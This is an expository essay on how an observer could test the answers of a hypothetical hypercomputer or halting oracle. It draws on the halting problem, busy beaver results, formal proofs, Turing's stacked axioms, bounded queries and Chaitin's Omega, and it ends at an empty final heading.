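# Verifying the answers of a claimed hypercomputer

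## What is a claimed hypercomputer, and what can its observer do?

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical device that computes something no ordinary computer could compute, however much time and memory it had. Nobody has built one, but the idea is well defined because uncomputable functions exist, and physicists and logicians have sketched designs that would exploit relativity or quantum mechanics. In his 1958 textbook *Computability and Unsolvability*, the American logician Martin Davis asked how anyone can rule out that visitors, perhaps extraterrestrial ones, will some day hand over a very complex device or "oracle" that "computes" a non-computable function. Davis did not expect this, and cited "fairly convincing reasons for believing that this will never happen". Sicard-Ramírez (2024) quotes both passages in *Hypercomputation*, a set of lecture slides.

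Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, complained that most of what he had read dealt with whether such a device can exist and paid little attention to whether anybody could recognise it. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, took up the second question. They began from Davis's visitors and asked how people could test the claim.

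### The halting problem

The usual standard for an "ordinary computer" is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine what the head does at each step and which internal state comes next. A single universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. Turing's thesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can compute any function for which there is an effective method, meaning step-by-step instructions that a person could follow without insight or ingenuity.

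Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is false. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. A device that answers every instance correctly is a halting oracle.

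No program can do this, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose some program H did decide halting. Then a programmer could use H as a part of another program, q, which works as follows:

1. q takes the text of a program p as its input.
2. q runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input.
3. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, q halts at once.

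So on any input p, q does the opposite of what p does on itself. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Textbooks commonly credit this argument to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, looked for it in his 1936 paper and did not find it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and one of the problems he proved undecidable was whether a program ever prints a given symbol. That problem and the halting problem can easily be translated into each other. The self-referential argument is in Stephen Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952), and the name "halting problem" first appears in the same book by Davis that describes the visitors.

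The proof does not make a halting oracle contradictory. If an oracle replaces H, q needs the oracle to run and is no longer an ordinary program. The oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so it does not have to judge q. Ord and Kieu made this reply in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* to writers who thought that self-reference ruled out hypercomputation in general. They explained that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which reverses what machines of that type do on their own descriptions. The same proof does show that the oracle cannot decide halting for programs that are allowed to consult it.

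Anyone who has the source code of an alleged halting decider can use the argument to write out q in full, which gives a particular question that the decider answers wrongly or not at all. But Davis's visitors may not supply any source code.

### The box and the observer

We trust an ordinary computer largely because we know how it works. Leitsch and colleagues note that someone who has the code can, in principle, prove mathematically how the machine behaves on all inputs. They don't expect such a proof for a hypercomputer of unknown origin, a situation they compare to Laplace confronted with a modern digital clock. They therefore treat the hypercomputer as a black box, where an outsider sees only the inputs, the outputs and the time in between. Formally, the box is a set of triples, each made up of a question, an answer and a computing time, and every question must have at least one answer.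 The box is deterministic if each question fixes both the answer and the time.

Friedman (2004) described an imaginary version of the black box in *Crystal Ball Theory*, posted to the same mailing list. "Hyperaliens" leave a lead-shielded ball in the Nevada desert, with a keyboard and a warning that any attempt to break the shield will destroy the contents. A user types in a Turing machine of at most 100 quadruples (lines of its rule table), and within a few moments the screen shows HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. The aliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers. The first research topic Friedman lists is how to test whether the ball is legitimate.

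The observer testing the machine can run any ordinary computation for any finite time, but nothing more. This is more power than any real laboratory has, since none has unlimited memory or can wait a trillion years for a result. A problem that defeats this observer cannot be solved with a faster computer or a larger budget, because the observer lacks only the ability to complete an infinite search.

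The visitors' exact claim also matters. In the terms of Leitsch and colleagues, a *strong hypercomputer* is a box whose input-output relation no Turing machine computes, such as a halting oracle. A *weak hypercomputer* may compute only what a Turing machine can, but it does so faster than any Turing machine. The definition uses a class of computable, non-decreasing functions that includes all the polynomials. The box's computing time must stay below some function in the class, while the running time of every Turing machine that gives the same answers must exceed every function in the class on all but finitely many inputs. Their example is a box that solves an EXPTIME-complete problem, one of the hardest problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential time, in only polynomial time.

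The weak claim is easier to check in one respect, because the observer can work out every answer independently, if slowly. The claim about speed is still hard to check. Any finite list of measured times lies below some polynomial (a large enough constant will do), so timing the machine can neither confirm nor refute that it runs in polynomial time. Leitsch and colleagues note that the observer needs at least some information about the polynomial, such as its maximum degree. If the visitors commit to an exact bound, a single answer that takes longer than the bound refutes their claim.

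### What waiting can settle

An observer who runs a program and is willing to wait indefinitely will see it halt after a finite time if it ever does. If the program never halts, the observer can't establish this by waiting, because as far as the observer knows, it could always halt at the next step.

Computer scientists classify problems by this asymmetry. A problem is in RE (for "recursively enumerable") if finite computation can confirm every true "yes" answer, and in coRE if finite computation can confirm every true "no". The halting problem is in RE, because running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. It is not in coRE. If some method could confirm every true case of "this program never halts", the observer could run the program and the method side by side, a few steps of each in turn, until one of them finished. That would decide halting by ordinary means, which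 the proof above excludes. Many individual programs obviously never halt, such as one whose only instruction sends it back to its own beginning, but no single method can confirm this for every program that never halts.

Some problems are in neither class. One is the central problem of Turing's 1936 paper, whether a program will print infinitely many digits, which is strictly harder than halting. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate it with a program that searches for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13, two apart) and prints one digit for each pair it finds. If the visitors' device answered questions of this sort, running the program would confirm neither a "yes" nor a "no", because at any point the program may have printed its last digit or may still print more. For halting, running the program can always confirm a correct "yes".

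### Why no finite record is uncomputable

Suppose next that the observer has asked the box 1,000 halting questions and that every answer was right. There are 2^1000 ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and for each there is a trivial program that stores those answers and prints them on request. One of these programs stores the correct answers, so it matches the box on everything the observer has seen without analysing any of the programs in the questions. Nobody needs to know which program it is. The same argument works for any finite number of questions, because only an infinite list of answers can be uncomputable and the observer only ever has a finite part of one. In his later criticism of the field, *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis similarly argued that no finite amount of data will distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one.

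This argument applies to the whole crystal ball, not just to its first thousand answers, because the ball accepts only finitely many programs. A machine with two tape symbols and 50 working states needs 100 quadruples to cover every situation, and each quadruple offers more than 200 choices of action and next state, so there are over 10^230 programs. A table with an answer for each would not fit into the observable universe, but it would still be finite, and a Turing machine with that table built in would do everything the ball does. Taranovsky (2004), in *On Hypercomputation*, called a size-bounded device of this kind a "weak hypercomputer" (Leitsch and colleagues later used the phrase in a different sense) and observed that it might have almost all the practical benefits of a true hypercomputer. He added that a true halting oracle must also handle inputs much longer than two to the power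 of the number of particles in the universe.

Chow saw that the stored-answers argument applies to ordinary machines as well as to claimed hypercomputers. A finite set of checks on a pocket calculator is equally consistent with a machine that multiplies, one that stores some products, and one that departs from multiplication just beyond the last test. Yet people do believe that calculators multiply, surely in part because engineers know the circuits and can work out from the design how a calculator will behave on untested inputs. The argument therefore shows that a list of answers alone cannot establish what any machine computes, but it does not prove that hypercomputers are nonsense.

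### Three questions about the device

An observer might want to know whether a particular answer is right, whether the device decides halting, or whether it computes anything uncomputable. These questions are easy to confuse, but a device can give a right answer without computing anything uncomputable, and one that does compute something uncomputable can still get a particular answer wrong.

| Device | Are the answers right? | Does it decide halting? | Does it compute anything uncomputable? |
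|---|---|---|---|
| Halting oracle | All of them | Yes | Yes |
| Halting oracle with one answer reversed | All but one | No | Yes |
| Friedman's crystal ball, if every answer is correct | All of them | No, it accepts only finitely many programs | No |
| Box with a fixed coin toss for each program | About half | No | Yes, with probability one |

The reversed answer in the second row means that the device does not decide halting, but its behaviour is still uncomputable. If an ordinary program could reproduce that behaviour, a programmer could add one line to correct the wrong answer and get an ordinary program that decides halting, which is impossible. An error by the visitors' device therefore does not show that it is only a Turing machine.

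The device in the last row is uncomputable and useless. There are far fewer programs than infinite sequences of coin tosses, so a random sequence almost surely matches the output of none of them. Svozil's *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* makes the corresponding point about numbers drawn at random from the continuum. Sicard-Ramírez discusses quantum devices that generate random bits, and notes that it is unclear how anyone could use those bits to solve an uncomputable problem. Proving that the visitors' box does something no Turing machine can do would therefore give no reason to believe what it displays about Goldbach's conjecture.

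The crystal ball is the opposite case, a device that computes nothing uncomputable but whose answers would be very valuable. Replying to Friedman in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), Davis agreed that the limit on program size removes the conceptual problems of hypercomputation, and he thought he could fit the Goldbach search into about 100 quadruples. But if the screen then read "doesn't halt", he asked, "Have we proved the Goldbach conjecture to anyone's satisfaction?" He clearly thought not, though he allowed that the answer might be different if the aliens explained how their machine works.

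Chow had raised a similar difficulty a month earlier. He imagined a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with an additional axiom asserting that some enormous infinite number exists. The device answers that the program will not halt. According to Chow, this might give the observer better grounds to think the axioms consistent. Or, if the observer already believed them consistent, the device might have passed a test and deserve more trust. Chow's third possibility was that the observer has learned nothing about the axioms or the device. The observer needs an independent opinion about the axioms to use the answer as a test of the device, and an independent reason to trust the device to use the answer as evidence about the axioms.

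## Which individual answers can be confirmed or refuted?

The answer about Chow's program was hard to use because the observer had no way to check it. The observer can check many other answers, most obviously by running the program. Here, confirming an answer means showing that it is true with a finite amount of ordinary computation, and refuting it means showing that it is false in the same way. Whether a run does either depends on what the device answered and what the program does.

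| Device's answer | What the program does | What running it achieves | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Halts | Confirms the answer | A halting time, so that the observer knows how long to wait |
| "Halts" | Never halts | Nothing | A halting time, which the run will contradict, or a proof that the program never halts |
| "Never halts" | Never halts | Nothing | A proof that the program never halts, if there is one |
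| "Never halts" | Halts | Refutes the answer | Nothing more is necessary |

If a program never halts, the observer only ever sees it still running, whichever answer the device gave. An observer who just runs programs could therefore never refute a device that always answered "halts", even though it would be wrong about every program that never halts. The observer could refute a device that always answered "never halts" by running any program that halts.

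### Asking for a halting time

The observer can make false "halts" answers refutable by also asking for the number of the step at which the program stops. This number is a certificate, which is extra information that lets the observer check an answer. The observer runs the program for that many steps, and if it stops at that step, the answer is right. A program that never halts will fail this check whatever number the device gives. A failed check refutes only the number, since the program might still halt later, but either way the observer knows that the device has made an error. This assumes that the device finishes writing the number. A later section covers devices that print digits endlessly.

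An observer could in principle use a number to check "never halts" as well. Every program has a deadline, a number of steps after which it will never halt if it has not halted already. An observer who knew the deadline could check the answer by running the program for that many steps. But no ordinary program can compute a correct deadline for every program, because it could then be used to decide halting. If the device supplies the deadline, the observer has no general way to check it, because "this program will not halt after step 1,000" is also a claim that something never happens.

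The longest halting time for programs of a given size grows faster than any computable function of that size. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a way to measure this growth, the "busy beaver" game. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols takes before halting, when started on a blank tape. Any such machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will therefore run forever. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

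Even a small machine can run for too long to watch. One six-state machine halts, but only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Here 2↑↑k means a tower of k twos, each the exponent of the one below, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Only the idealised observer could wait for this machine to stop. A real laboratory may therefore be unable to check a correct "halts" by running the program, even if it is given the correct halting time. There are quicker ways to check long runs, which are covered later with questioning the device.

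### The five-state busy beaver

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so S(5) is at least that large. To prove that S(5) is no larger, somebody had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would never halt. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would.

An online collaboration called bbchallenge determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They checked it with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. Five-state machines have about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables. The proof fills in each rule only when a machine's run reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine.

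The machines that halt were easy, because a modern computer can simulate 47 million steps quickly. For most of the others, the collaborators wrote "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines. Almost all the deciders look for a set of configurations (a configuration is the state, the tape and the position of the head) with three properties:

1. The machine's starting configuration is in the set.
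2. From any configuration in the set, one step of the machine leads to another configuration in the set.
3. No configuration in the set is a halting one.

A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, and so can never halt. For example, suppose a machine in state A that reads a blank always writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. The set could then consist of all configurations in which the machine is in state A and the cells under the head and to its right are blank. The blank starting tape is in this set, each step stays in it, and the machine never halts in it. The set is infinite, but it can be described in one sentence, and a computer can quickly check these three properties. A finite proof can therefore show that the machine runs forever, which watching it run could not.

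Thirteen machines resisted all the deciders and needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, does eventually fall into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparently chaotic behaviour. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, takes up almost 7,000 lines. (Skelet is the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose 2003 program had left 43 machines unsolved.)

For the last machines in his four-state proof, Brady inspected printouts until it was clear "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. Readers have to trust his judgement. They do not need to trust the contributors to the five-state proof, some of whom are anonymous, or mxdys, the pseudonymous person who released the Coq version, because anyone can run the checker again. An observer could check a proof from Davis's extraterrestrial visitors in the same way, without knowing anything about its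 origin.

Now that S(5) is known, an observer can check any answer about whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps. But this limit is known only because people had already proved that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, fewer than 1,000 six-state machines were still undecided in August 2026. Blanchard and colleagues expect some six-state machines to be mathematically very hard, and call them "cryptids".

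### Formal proofs as certificates

Many famous mathematical claims amount to the claim that some program never halts. Blanchard and colleagues report that a machine with only 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Such a machine has at most 50 rules, and each rule splits into at most two of the quadruples that Friedman's crystal ball accepts, one to write a symbol and one to move the head. So Davis was right to think that the search would fit into about 100 quadruples.

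The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, takes more states. In *Three announcements* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a 744-state machine, made with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts if and only if the hypothesis has a counterexample. If the visitors' device had answered at that time that this machine never halts, the observer could not have confirmed the answer by running the machine, however long they ran it.

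On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long, written for the proof checker Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities checked that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, and they ran several independently written checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that one of the independent checkers accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. Combined with a proof that the 744-state machine does what its designers intended, this confirms that the machine never halts,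 without anyone having to understand the 17 million lines.

An observer who lacks a proof that p never halts can use the device to look for one. The observer first picks a formal system, such as ZFC from Chow's example. A computer can check whether a given text is a valid proof in that system, so the observer can write a program that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and stops if it finds a proof that p never halts. The observer can then ask the device whether this program halts. If the device answers "halts", the observer runs the program and, provided the answer was true, will eventually have a proof.

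The observer could have run the search without the device, but the device can indicate whether the search is worth starting and make it much shorter. The observer asks whether there is a proof that begins with the letter A, then whether there is one that begins with B, and so on until the answer is yes, and then asks about the second character. Each of these is a halting question about a slightly different search. With an alphabet of 100 characters, finding a proof of a million characters takes at most about 100 million questions, while a blind search could have to go through as many as 100^1,000,000 texts. The observer does not have to trust the device, because a proof checker can test the finished text. A dishonest device could still waste the observer's time by leading them through a text that never ends.

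Confirmation by proof relies on the fairly modest assumption that the formal system is consistent (free of contradictions). Suppose ZFC proved that p never halts, but p did halt. The complete record of p's run would then be a proof in ZFC that p halts, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent and proves that a program never halts, that program runs forever.

### Why some programs have no proof

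To cover every program that never halts with one formal system, the observer would need a system that is both checkable, so that an ordinary computer can recognise a valid proof, and sound, so that it never proves anything false. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. A system that accepts every statement is checkable and covers all the programs, but it is not sound. A system that takes all the true "never halts" statements as its axioms is sound, but the observer cannot tell which statements are its axioms.

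No system can meet both requirements and also cover every program. If one did, searching through the system's proofs would confirm every true "never halts" answer. The argument about coRE showed that no single method can do that.

If a particular system T is sound, we can also write down a program that never halts but that T cannot prove never halts. Let g be the program that searches for a proof in T that g itself never halts, and that stops if it finds one. (By the recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own text.) If T had such a proof, g would find it and halt, and T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, there is no such proof, and g searches forever. We had to assume that T is sound to show that g never halts, and T cannot prove its own soundness.

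Even where proofs exist, there is no computable limit on their length. Leitsch and colleagues prove this for any problem whose "yes" answers a proof system can confirm but which no program can decide. Suppose there were a computable function g such that every provable statement x had a proof with at most g(|x|) symbols, where |x| is the length of x. Because the alphabet is finite, there are only finitely many strings that short. A program could compute g(|x|), list all those strings and check whether any of them proved x. If none did, x would have no proof. The program would therefore decide the problem, which contradicts the assumption that no program can.

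The halting problem meets the conditions of the theorem. So does the narrower problem of deciding which programs ZFC can prove will never halt, if ZFC is consistent. Leitsch and colleagues point out that no polynomial can limit the length of the proofs for an undecidable problem. A Sudoku solution, by contrast, may be hard to find but is never much longer than the puzzle.

They then conclude that one "cannot expect to obtain a full proof" of halting or non-halting from the hypercomputer, and that any verification of non-halting it supplied would lie outside computational proof systems. The first conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. Every proof is finite, and the theorem does not rule out the device printing one. But the observer has no length at which to give up, since a proof might always turn up among longer texts. The second conclusion holds for a device that verifies *all*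 its answers, because no single proof system covers them all. But an ordinary proof may well exist for a particular program, as it does for every five-state machine that never halts.

### A search for contradictions in ZFC

The program g refers to itself and might seem contrived. A more natural example is a machine that works like Chow's program but for ZFC alone, and halts if it ever derives a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that such a proof would amount to ZFC proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of that kind.

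The machine does not have to be large. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. Its published form had 7,910 states and relied on a combinatorial statement of Friedman's instead of searching for a contradiction directly. Others soon built smaller machines that do search directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a record of 432 states from August 2025, followed by records of 335, 254, 230 and 215 in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which comes with a formal verification in Rocq (formerly Coq). The verification makes it more reliable than the records down to 432. Shawn Ligocki, in notes by Ligocki and House, had said that he knew of no formal verification for any of those and that all of them might contain small bugs.

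These machines search for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and some of them leave out another axiom as well. These omissions don't affect whether the machines halt because, as Matthew House explains in the same notes, a contradiction in ZFC could be translated step by step into one in the weaker systems. So each machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, assuming its builders made no mistake.

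The list also narrows down where ZF can no longer determine busy beaver values. ZF can prove the value of S(5), because the techniques in the Coq proof do not go beyond ZF, but it cannot prove the value of S(215) if it is consistent and sound. The smallest number of states at which ZF fails is therefore from 6 to 215, and BusyBeaverWiki records Aaronson's conjecture that it is at most 20.

Suppose the device answers "never halts" for the 215-state machine. Neither running the machine nor any proof in ZFC will confirm this. If the answer is wrong, the observer could in principle refute it by waiting for the machine to find the contradiction, but a long wait without one is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Yedidia and Aaronson ran their 2016 machines for about a day, and none halted. Aaronson warned readers not to draw conclusions from this, because a machine they had built the same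 way to test whether all square numbers are less than 5 took over an hour to reach 9.

If the device answers "halts" and ZFC is in fact consistent, the observer cannot refute the answer with a ZFC proof either, since that would require proving that the machine never halts. The observer can still test the device by asking for the step at which the machine halts. When the machine reaches that step without stopping, the observer has found an error without relying on any assumption about set theory.

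A ZFC proof that a program never halts is convincing only if ZFC is consistent, which is also what the device's answer "never halts" means for the 215-state machine. Most mathematicians assume ZFC is consistent because they understand the axioms and because about a century of work has turned up no contradiction, but neither reason is a finite computation that confirms the device's answer.

### Turing's stacked axioms

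An observer who does believe that ZFC is consistent can simply add this belief as a new axiom. Write F for the original system and Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent. The system F + Con(F) proves immediately that the search for contradictions in F never halts. It cannot prove the same about a search for contradictions in F + Con(F), but the observer can add another axiom to deal with that, and so on:

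- F₀ = F
- F₁ = F₀ + Con(F₀)
- F₂ = F₁ + Con(F₁), and so on for every whole number
- F_ω = F together with all of the axioms Con(F₀), Con(F₁), Con(F₂), …
- F_ω+1 = F_ω + Con(F_ω)

The symbol ω stands for the first stage after all the finite ones, and the stack can continue beyond it. Anyone who accepts F as sound has good reason to accept each of these additions. Does every program that never halts have a proof of that fact somewhere in the stack?

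Turing studied this question in his doctoral thesis of 1938 and showed that, for any program M that never halts, some version of F_ω+1 proves that fact. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, gives the proof and explains why the result is more disappointing than it first sounds. F_ω has infinitely many axioms, so specifying it takes a program that lists them, and different listing programs can lead to systems of different strength. Turing's listing program, P, depends on M. It first prints the axioms of F. Then, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it runs M for t steps. If M has not halted, P prints Con(F_t), the axiom that belongs there. If M has halted, P prints Con(F_P), where F_P is the system whose axioms P is listing.

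By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that asserts its own consistency is inconsistent, so if M halts, F_P is inconsistent. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the system, and the axiom Con(F_P) rules out the inconsistency, so F_P + Con(F_P) can prove that M never halts. When M does run forever, P never prints the odd axiom, and its output is the usual list of axioms for F_ω.

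The recipe gives a proof for every program M, including those that halt. If M halts after a trillion steps, F_P + Con(F_P) still "proves" that M never halts, but only because F_P is inconsistent and the added axiom is false. The observer can see how P was put together, but to know that it lists the right axioms they must know that it will never print Con(F_P), which means knowing that M never halts. So if the visitors' device printed P as a certificate for the answer "never halts", the observer would be no better off than with the answer alone. One of Aaronson's readers noticed that P could just as well print a plainly false statement if M halts. Aaronson agreed, and thought Turing had avoided this because Turing wanted a program that provably printed only consistency axioms.

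Aaronson wondered whether a stack that continued as far as possible, with its listing programs fixed in advance, could do without the trick. François Dorais pointed him to two papers from 1962. In one, Solomon Feferman showed that some ways of continuing the stack prove every true "never halts" statement, and in the other, he and Clifford Spector showed that not all of them do. Each continuation is a path through a set called O, which contains notations for the successive stages. Feferman and Spector proved that any path that yields all the true statements must be more complicated than O. Even a genuine halting oracle could not decide which notations belong to O.

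## What can be learned by checking the answers against each other?

For some programs that never halt, the observer cannot confirm the device's answer by running the program or by finding a proof. The observer can still compare that answer with the device's other answers and test the device on programs already known to halt or to run forever.

### Test sets

Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the device on a finite set of programs, some that halt and some that don't, for which people already have the answers and preferably the proofs. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that the device decides halting, unless the visitors claimed only that it is usually right.

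The five-state machines would make a convenient test set, because the Coq proof settles whether each one halts. A random sample would not be very demanding, since only 13 machines needed individual proofs. Even on the full set, a device could get every answer right by running each machine for a billion steps and answering "never halts" for any still running, because no five-state machine halts after step 47,176,870.

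Harder programs would catch that device, but an ordinary program can pass any test set whose answers people can prove in ZFC. Given a program p, it alternates between running p and searching for a ZFC proof that p never halts, and it answers when p halts or the search finds a proof. If ZFC is consistent, this program never gives a wrong answer. Unlike a halting oracle, it gives no answer for some programs, and it takes longer when the shortest proof is longer.

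Leitsch and colleagues therefore propose also comparing response times. If the device takes as long over a program that just jumps back to its own beginning as it does over Skelet #17, whose proof is almost 7,000 lines long, they think this would at least indicate that the device works differently from a computable proof system, though it would not verify the device. The evidence is weak, because a stored table of answers also responds in constant time, and a slow proof searcher could delay its easy answers. The observer can make a stored table less likely by inventing new problems after the device arrives.

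Shipman (1998), in the mailing-list post *Church-Turing hypothesis*, wrote that an observer would have to see that the device always answers, never answers "no halt" for a machine that halts, and never answers "halt" for a machine that provably does not. These conditions still allow the device to answer "halt" wrongly for a machine that runs forever but can't be proved to. Shipman thought such observations would not be fully satisfactory without some explanation of how the device works.

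### The same program in disguise

An observer can check the device's answers against each other without knowing the correct ones. The simplest method is to ask about the same program twice in different forms. For example, the observer can add a rule that the program never uses, which changes its text but not its behaviour. If the device answers "halts" for one version and "never halts" for the other, one of the answers is wrong. A device that assigned each program text a fixed answer by coin toss would fail about half of these comparisons.

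A better way to disguise any program that halts is to add a long, pointless count at the start. The new program still halts, but a device that stops checking after a billion steps will answer "never halts" if the count is longer than that. The observer doesn't need to know the device's limit, because a very short program can count to an enormous number.

Before answering, a device might remove unused rules and delays that disguise a program, but no ordinary program can always tell whether two programs either both halt or both run forever. If one could, a programmer could use it to decide whether any program halts by comparing that program with an obvious endless loop.

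### Combining programs

The observer can also combine two programs, p and q, into one:

- *p-or-q* runs both programs, a few steps of each in turn, and stops as soon as either stops. Running programs in turn like this is called dovetailing.
- *p-and-q* runs p, and if p stops, runs q.

The correct answers for p and q determine the correct answers for both combinations. If the device answers "never halts" for p and for q but "halts" for p-or-q, it has made an error. The observer may not be able to find out which answer is wrong. Running p and q will eventually show if either one halts, but if neither does, the wrong answer is the one about p-or-q, and running the programs will never reveal that.

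There is no way to build *not-p*, a program that halts if and only if p does not, because running it alongside p would decide halting. The check therefore can't catch a device that answers "halts" for everything or one that answers "never halts" for everything, since both satisfy all the and/or relations. To rule them out, the observer needs at least one program independently known to halt and one independently known never to halt.

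Leitsch and colleagues suggest asking the device to compare the solutions of several problems, which might not require it to solve each one separately. Their analogy is Deutsch's problem, in which a quantum computer finds out whether a function gives different values for 0 and 1 without finding out either value. The corresponding question for halting is whether exactly one of two programs, p and q, halts. A theorem in Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, a survey of how many oracle questions various problems need, implies that no single halting question can settle this. Two questions are enough, one about a program that halts if either p or q does, and one about a program that halts only if both do. If the first program halts and the second does not, exactly one of p and q halts. The observer can then run p and q until one stops, and conclude that the other never will.

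### Counting the programs that halt

This method also works for more than two programs, and then it needs fewer questions than there are programs. In the survey *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory*, Gasarch explains how to settle three programs with two questions. According to the survey, Richard Beigel, Louise Hay and James Owings independently discovered the general method in the early 1980s. It settles 2^n − 1 programs with n questions, so three questions are enough for seven programs.

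Call the programs A to G, and suppose that A, C and F halt and the other four run forever. For any number k, the observer can write a program that dovetails all seven and stops once k of them have stopped. "Do at least k of these halt?" is therefore a single halting question. With a correct device, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The observer asks whether at least four halt. The answer is no, so the count is between 0 and 3.
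2. The observer asks whether at least two halt. The answer is yes, so the count is 2 or 3.
3. The observer asks whether at least three halt. The answer is yes, so the count is 3.
4. The observer dovetails all seven programs until three have stopped. These turn out to be A, C and F, so B, D, E and G never halt.

If the first answer had been yes, the observer would have asked about six next. Three yes/no answers are just enough to distinguish the eight possible counts, from 0 to 7. For 1,000 programs, ten questions are enough. In Gasarch's example the count is 783, so once 783 programs have stopped, the observer knows that the other 217 never will.

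Running the programs confirms that at least three of the seven halt, but it cannot confirm that no more do. That would require confirming the answer that the program waiting for a fourth one to stop never halts. The observer's four conclusions about B, D, E and G all depend on this answer, so a proof of it would confirm all four. But since A, C and F have already stopped, the answer is equivalent to the claim that none of the other four ever halts, and the observer has no better reason to believe it than to believe the four conclusions together.

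The device's count of halting programs can be too high or too low. Suppose it answers that at least four programs halt but not five, when only A, C and F do. The observer sees those three stop and then waits forever for a fourth, drawing no false conclusion but never finishing. The observer can avoid this by also asking for the step at which the fourth program stops.

Now suppose the device wrongly answers that exactly two halt. If A and C stop first, the observer ends the run and wrongly concludes that F never halts. If the observer continued, F would eventually stop and show that the count was wrong. But the observer can't tell from the run how long to continue, and if the count were right, the wait would never end.

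Gasarch's survey proves that no method can correctly determine which of any n programs halt using fewer than n questions and still finish whatever the device answers. Suppose a method did this with n − 1 questions. There are at most 2^(n−1) possible series of answers, so an ordinary program could try them all and list every verdict the method might reach. But n programs can halt or not halt in 2^n different patterns, so at least one pattern is missing from the list. A programmer can then write n programs that each work out this list for those same n programs, find the first missing pattern, and halt or run forever as that pattern requires. The method's verdict about these programs is wrong even if the device answers every question correctly. So any correct method that uses fewer than n questions can leave the observer waiting forever if the device gives false answers.

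### The digits of Omega

One could write all the answers to the halting problem as the digits of a single real number, with a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes such a number. The halting probability Omega, which Gregory Chaitin introduced, needs far fewer digits for the same answers because it works like the count of halting programs.

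Suppose a universal computer reads its program from a series of coin tosses, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. Omega is the probability that the computer halts. The chance of tossing any particular n-bit program is 2^−n, so Omega is the sum of these chances over all programs that halt.

If the device supplies the first n binary digits of Omega, the observer can determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. The observer dovetails all programs and adds 2^−(program length) to a running total whenever one halts. The total must eventually reach the number given by those n digits. After that, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^−n to the total and change the first n digits.

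Leitsch and colleagues report that, for a particular universal computer, programs of 3,484 and 7,780 bits are enough to search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, respectively. The first 7,780 digits of that computer's Omega would therefore settle both. If the digits from the device are too high, the running total will never reach them. If they are too low, the total will eventually pass them by enough to refute them, but there is no computable limit on how long that might take.

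Mathematicians already know the first few digits of Omega, so the observer can use those as another test set. Leitsch and colleagues also mention applying the usual statistical tests of randomness, since Omega's digits are random in a precise sense, but a box that tosses coins would pass those statistical tests too.

### Recomputing an answer from other answers

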